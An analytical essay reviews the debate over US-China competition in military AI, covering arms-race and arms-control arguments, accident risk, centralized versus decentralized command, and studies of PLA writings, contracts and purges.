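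Scharre doubts that "race" is the right word, but he still worries that each side will automate because it fears the other will, leaving both less safe. Robert Work, later the commission's vice chair, once asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre compares the danger to stock markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes. An exchange can halt trading until people understand what happened, but nobody can halt a war that way. He expects fighting on that scale to be decades off and admits that he does not know how to limit its speed.

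Accidents are a more immediate worry. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The program manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline. No foreign rival was forcing the pace, so the case shows that militaries also cut corners under other kinds of pressure. A race with China would add to that pressure, but ending the race would not remove it. Scharre told TIME that his concern about AI accidents is a minority view among national security officials, who tend to prioritize staying ahead.

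In 2021, The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compared the commission's warnings to the bomber and missile "gaps" that American politicians feared during the Cold War. It predicted "a new arms race in emerging technologies" that would push aside medical research and climate policy. It also asked whether AI would decide future battles, a fair question that the commission had done little to answer. Some of the article's predictions were overdone. It predicted that universities would become outposts of the Pentagon and that scholars with the slightest link to China would lose their jobs, though it acknowledged that the commissioners opposed cutting all scientific ties.

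Jacob Stokes, Scharre and Josh Wallin of CNAS make a more moderate proposal in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (2025), a Breaking Defense opinion piece in which Freedberg had no part. They still want American superiority in military AI, but they also want Washington to share methods of testing AI weapons with other countries, write common technical standards with allies, and talk to Beijing about dangers to both countries. Their main example is the existing US–Chinese agreement that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. They suggest that Trump and Xi could invite other nuclear powers to join it and have officials work out how to verify it.

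Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank. They agree with Scharre that AI is not a class of weapons, but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that inspectors can count missiles but can't see whether an AI model is being used to write a legal brief or to help with hacking. Like the commission, they expect China to cheat on any agreement while the United States keeps it. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and go "as quickly as possible". Their article discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the argument about verification, and that Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

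The objection is strong against a treaty that limits how capable AI may become, but much weaker against what CNAS proposes. If China broke a promise to test its weapons properly, the United States would lose little by having tested its own. It would give up even less by making the nuclear pledge, since human control of nuclear weapons is already American policy.

Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy, an embargo, is also hard to police. They describe an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and attempts by Chinese organizations to rent the same chips through cloud services. An embargo is still easier to police than a treaty, because most of the chips and machines start out in American or allied hands. But Dodge and Hochberg cite independent estimates that this control over the supply has a half-life of five to ten years. They think proper controls could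 make it ten, but concede that nobody is enforcing the controls that strictly today.

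## Which military will use AI better, and how far China has got

A chip embargo matters only if the PLA could use the chips well. People who want to race China and people who reject the word "race" disagree mostly about whether the PLA can turn its ideas on intelligentized warfare into effective forces. Freedberg examined that question most fully in his early 2024 Breaking Defense story on the "centralization trap". Like Scharre, he cared more about who will use AI well than about who invents it first.

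One US Army general called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". The retired Army scientist Alexander Kott told Freedberg that a field headquarters survives for only minutes there. Systems destruction warfare targets hubs like American air operations centers. An army can respond by using AI to make its headquarters stronger or to make front-line units less dependent on one.

### Headquarters or front line

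With enough AI, a central staff could absorb data from the whole war zone and coordinate missiles and cyberattacks launched thousands of miles apart against one target. Kott thinks such coordination has to happen at a high level. Sidharth Kaushal, the story's main critic of central command, agreed that there is a "perfectly coherent argument" for an all-powerful theater commander, and that centrally commanded forces can be very lethal when everything goes right. Freedberg adds that the technology also suits central command, because the largest AI models need more computing power than any one user's machine has, and a single warehouse of servers can run them for everybody.

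But a central staff needs hundreds or thousands of links to its scattered units. Even a staff in a bunker deep inside mainland China has to communicate with exposed ships and aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that ten missile batteries have to fire together to overwhelm a ship's defenses, and each battery's link to headquarters has a 90 percent chance of surviving the enemy's jamming. If the links fail independently, the chance that all ten receive the order is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, and it falls to zero if the enemy destroys the headquarters first.

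Battery commanders who are allowed to fire on their own judgment can act even when every communications link is down. But they probably won't fire at the same moment or at the same ship, so each ship can shoot down their missiles a few at a time.

Better links change the result a lot. If each link has a 99 percent chance of surviving, all ten batteries receive the order about 90 percent of the time. Kott's proposed AI would reroute traffic around dead relays and hold back bulky video so that target coordinates get through. The more an army depends on its links, the more this would help, so a centralized PLA would benefit at least as much as an American force.

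AI can also help the front line directly. Dave Sterling, founder of the analytics company Royce GEO, told Freedberg that a satellite antenna used to weigh 160 pounds and took three men to carry. Now one person with a laptop, a Starlink terminal and a battery can run image-recognition software from a pickup truck. Sterling has an interest in saying so. The laptop still needs a satellite, but thousands of small satellites are harder to knock out than a handful of big ones. Like Groen, Kaushal thinks AI could shrink a command post. He adds that even a small one near the front could then plan complex operations.

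Every army will use some of both. "In reality, it's always a mix," Kott said. In a war with heavy jamming, an army's performance will depend on how well it can shift decisions toward the front when communication links fail, and that depends on whether its leaders trust junior officers.

### Whether Beijing would let go

Freedberg's experts disagree about this. Kaushal pointed to the "Five Incapables", the PLA's official criticism of its own officers, which includes the charge that lower-ranking officers cope badly with uncertainty and confusion. Kevin Pollpeter of CNA said that PLA writings on informatized warfare favor pushing authority down to the lowest levels, but that it was debatable whether this would happen in practice. The PLA is the Communist Party's army, not the country's, and Pollpeter thinks the political commissars who represent the party in its units have, if anything, gained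 power under Xi.

Dean Cheng objected to the assumption that authoritarian countries can't innovate, which he called "highly ahistorical". He cited Nazi Germany, which developed rockets, assault rifles and the Blitzkrieg. The Blitzkrieg is his best example because it relied on junior officers acting without waiting for orders. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought it "too early to call" whether China's leaders would listen to the country's advocates of delegation.

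Kott criticized his own side, saying he was "not terribly impressed" with American efforts. In his view, they keep producing more expensive and complicated communications systems that don't connect with one another.

Freedberg ends the story by inferring from the Five Incapables that China's leaders will be reluctant to delegate, which he calls a weakness that Western forces can exploit. Cheng and Beauchamp-Mustafaga do not go nearly that far. His conclusion also assumes that American units would fight on better than Chinese ones after both have lost touch with headquarters, and Kott's complaint is a reason to doubt that. Freedberg mentions the Pentagon's top-down bureaucracy earlier in the story but leaves it out of the ending.

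### What Chinese authors admit

Since then, researchers have published several large studies of Chinese sources, which allow a better test than a handful of interviews. For the 2024 study of China's military AI roadblocks, CSET's Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and defense industry engineers or researchers another 16.

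Most of these authors believed the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University, often called China's MIT, wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks is probably an overstatement. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the armed forces keep some of their data on paper and seldom digitize it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises are not challenging enough to make up for that. Others worried about poor sensors, missing technical standards and weak testing.

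The complaints about communications bear most directly on Freedberg's question. Some authors wrote that a drone or other machine often cannot send what it collects to a processing center in real time. This is a serious fault in any army, and a crippling one if the army decides everything at the center. Some of these authors want machines to act more independently so they need fewer communications links, and several want networks that reorganize themselves when parts fail. Their reasons are technical and do not depend on anyone trusting junior officers more.

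These articles are limited evidence. The writers may not know about secret programs, censors may have removed the bluntest criticism, and engineers who want research money have a reason to emphasize the gap with the United States. Nearly all the articles also predate ChatGPT.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. More than a third (132) dealt with military AI. Forty discussed its use in command decisions, compared with 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing what people think and 10 on following events on the battlefield.

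Takagi found that PLA authors know the dangers well, including weapons that escape control, false or poisoned data, and wars that escalate faster than politicians can react. They are betting on AI anyway, because they expect much larger models to develop abilities that today's models lack. One article cites the horse manure that piled up in London's streets in the early twentieth century, a problem that nobody solved until cars replaced the horses. Takagi instead compares their thinking to that of Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist who argued in the 1920s that bombers alone could win a war, though no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of bombing.

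Some of the articles predict that AI will take over command in phases. At first a commander would ask a language model about similar past battles. Later the model would draft entire operational plans, and in the last phase AI would dominate decisions throughout the battle. Other articles in the sample insist that humans will remain in charge. But the first group shows that a general who distrusts junior officers can, instead of trusting them more, hope that software will do their thinking.

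### What the PLA is trying to buy

Contracts are better evidence of intentions than essays, because someone has to pay for them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these contracts amount to at most about 0.1% of that. The study leaves out classified purchases, and nobody outside China knows how large those are.

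The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent.

The money went to a surprisingly wide range of suppliers. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. State-owned companies still won the most valuable contracts, averaging about $747,000 each, against $170,000 for companies that report no state ownership. The mix of suppliers gives some support to FPRI's claim that Beijing is steering commercial companies toward military needs, but McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether government policy was the cause. Companies that report no state ownership may also have close ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, is an offshoot of a speech-recognition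 company that played a key role in surveillance programs in Xinjiang and Tibet. One of its 20 contracts was for a decision-support system.

An award notice contains little information about the product. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) therefore examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years, in which the PLA describes what it wants companies to build. They found and translated the requests using keywords and an OpenAI model, then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese.

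The PLA sought both of the options Freedberg described. For headquarters, it wanted software that follows world events through news and social media and predicts how they will develop. It also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. For the front line, it asked for battlefield networks that connect individual soldiers, vehicles and other equipment. It also requested technology for finding submarines, where the United States has an advantage, and for detecting and interfering with satellite communications, which could disrupt a setup like Sterling's laptop in the pickup truck.

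Probasco and colleagues think decision aids matter especially to the PLA because it sees them as a way to compensate for weak officers. This supports the first half of Freedberg's inference, that Chinese leaders distrust their subordinates, but weakens the second half, because the PLA has noticed the problem and is looking for a remedy. The remedy may not work, because software that lacks combat data will give poor advice and an inexperienced officer is less likely to notice.

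These documents do not show whether it works. Most of the requests have small budgets, often with deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues read them as signs of wide experimentation and say they cannot measure what the PLA has adopted. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual ones, so other specialists will have trouble checking their reading. Bresnick also worked on all three CSET studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate researchers, though he drew on different material each time.

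The short deadlines are probably the most worrying finding for the United States. An army that orders many cheap prototypes and tests them within months can learn quickly, even if most of them fail. But many of the requests exclude companies less than three years old, which seems likely to keep out some new ideas.

### Machines in place of officers

Xi's distrust of his commanders has become much more visible since Freedberg wrote. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only one remains, a career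 discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi's distrust drives both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, because he hopes machines will make up for commanders he does not trust.

*PLA Daily* has repeatedly said that humans will stay in charge of AI. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that the number explicitly stating that the commander has final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of the increase came from the paper writing more about AI, with 967 articles in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. The share of AI articles that included the statement rose from about 5% to 6%. Lim counted key phrases and treats the result as evidence of the institution's official position, which may differ from what officers privately believe.

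All this suggests Freedberg is right about delegation to people, but drone swarms would allow the PLA to decentralize without having to trust junior officers. Some writers in Takagi's sample imagine large groups of cheap machines that coordinate like a flock of birds. Such a swarm could keep fighting after it lost contact with headquarters, and Xi would not have to worry about its political loyalty. The same newspaper also prints warnings about weapons that get out of control, so the party may be as nervous about independent machines as it is about independent officers.

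China may already lead the United States in AI for drone swarms, as one Taiwan-based analyst has said. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised some 200 drones, according to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). A televised test is weak evidence of how a swarm would perform under jamming, and neither army in Ukraine had managed anything similar at the front by late 2025. But the test is a reason not to assume that the United States leads in every area of military AI.

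Overall, the same article portrays China as behind and choosing its projects carefully. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Defense News that Chinese academics write frankly that China cannot close the overall gap with the United States for now. That matches what Bresnick found in articles from several years earlier, before China's language models became competitive.

Chinese military researchers have also borrowed from the leader, the United States, by training their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported this finding from a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The technique, known as distillation, trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its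 defense systems* points out that export controls can restrict chips but not the text that American models produce.

Distilled models are small enough to run locally, so a unit can use them after losing its connection to a distant server. They therefore weaken Freedberg's point that the technology favors the center, and they help both armies. The papers and patents show only what Chinese researchers have tried, but equipment is beginning to appear. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle in February 2025 that runs on DeepSeek's AI and can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. Party officials promoted it as a showcase, so the unveiling is not good evidence of how well it performs in the field.

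The PLA is trying to make up for its lack of combat experience by studying other countries' wars. China is studying drone tactics in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026), but it can learn only so much from a war it isn't fighting.

Senator Mike Rounds has warned that China's AI-aided targeting networks advanced faster than expected. If he is right, Chinese authors' accounts of communications problems in 2020–2022 may be out of date, and American ships would be in more danger. PLA requests for ship-tracking software fit his warning but do not show that China has a working network. China could also have advanced faster than expected without overtaking the United States.

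American forces have already used AI in a major war, which is stronger evidence of their ability than any Chinese test or contract. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News in April that the United States and Israel were using it to identify targets and plan missions in the Iran war, and that he saw no reason why the PLA would not learn from them. But identifying targets and planning missions is largely headquarters work, and success at it does not show that American units could keep fighting without their headquarters.
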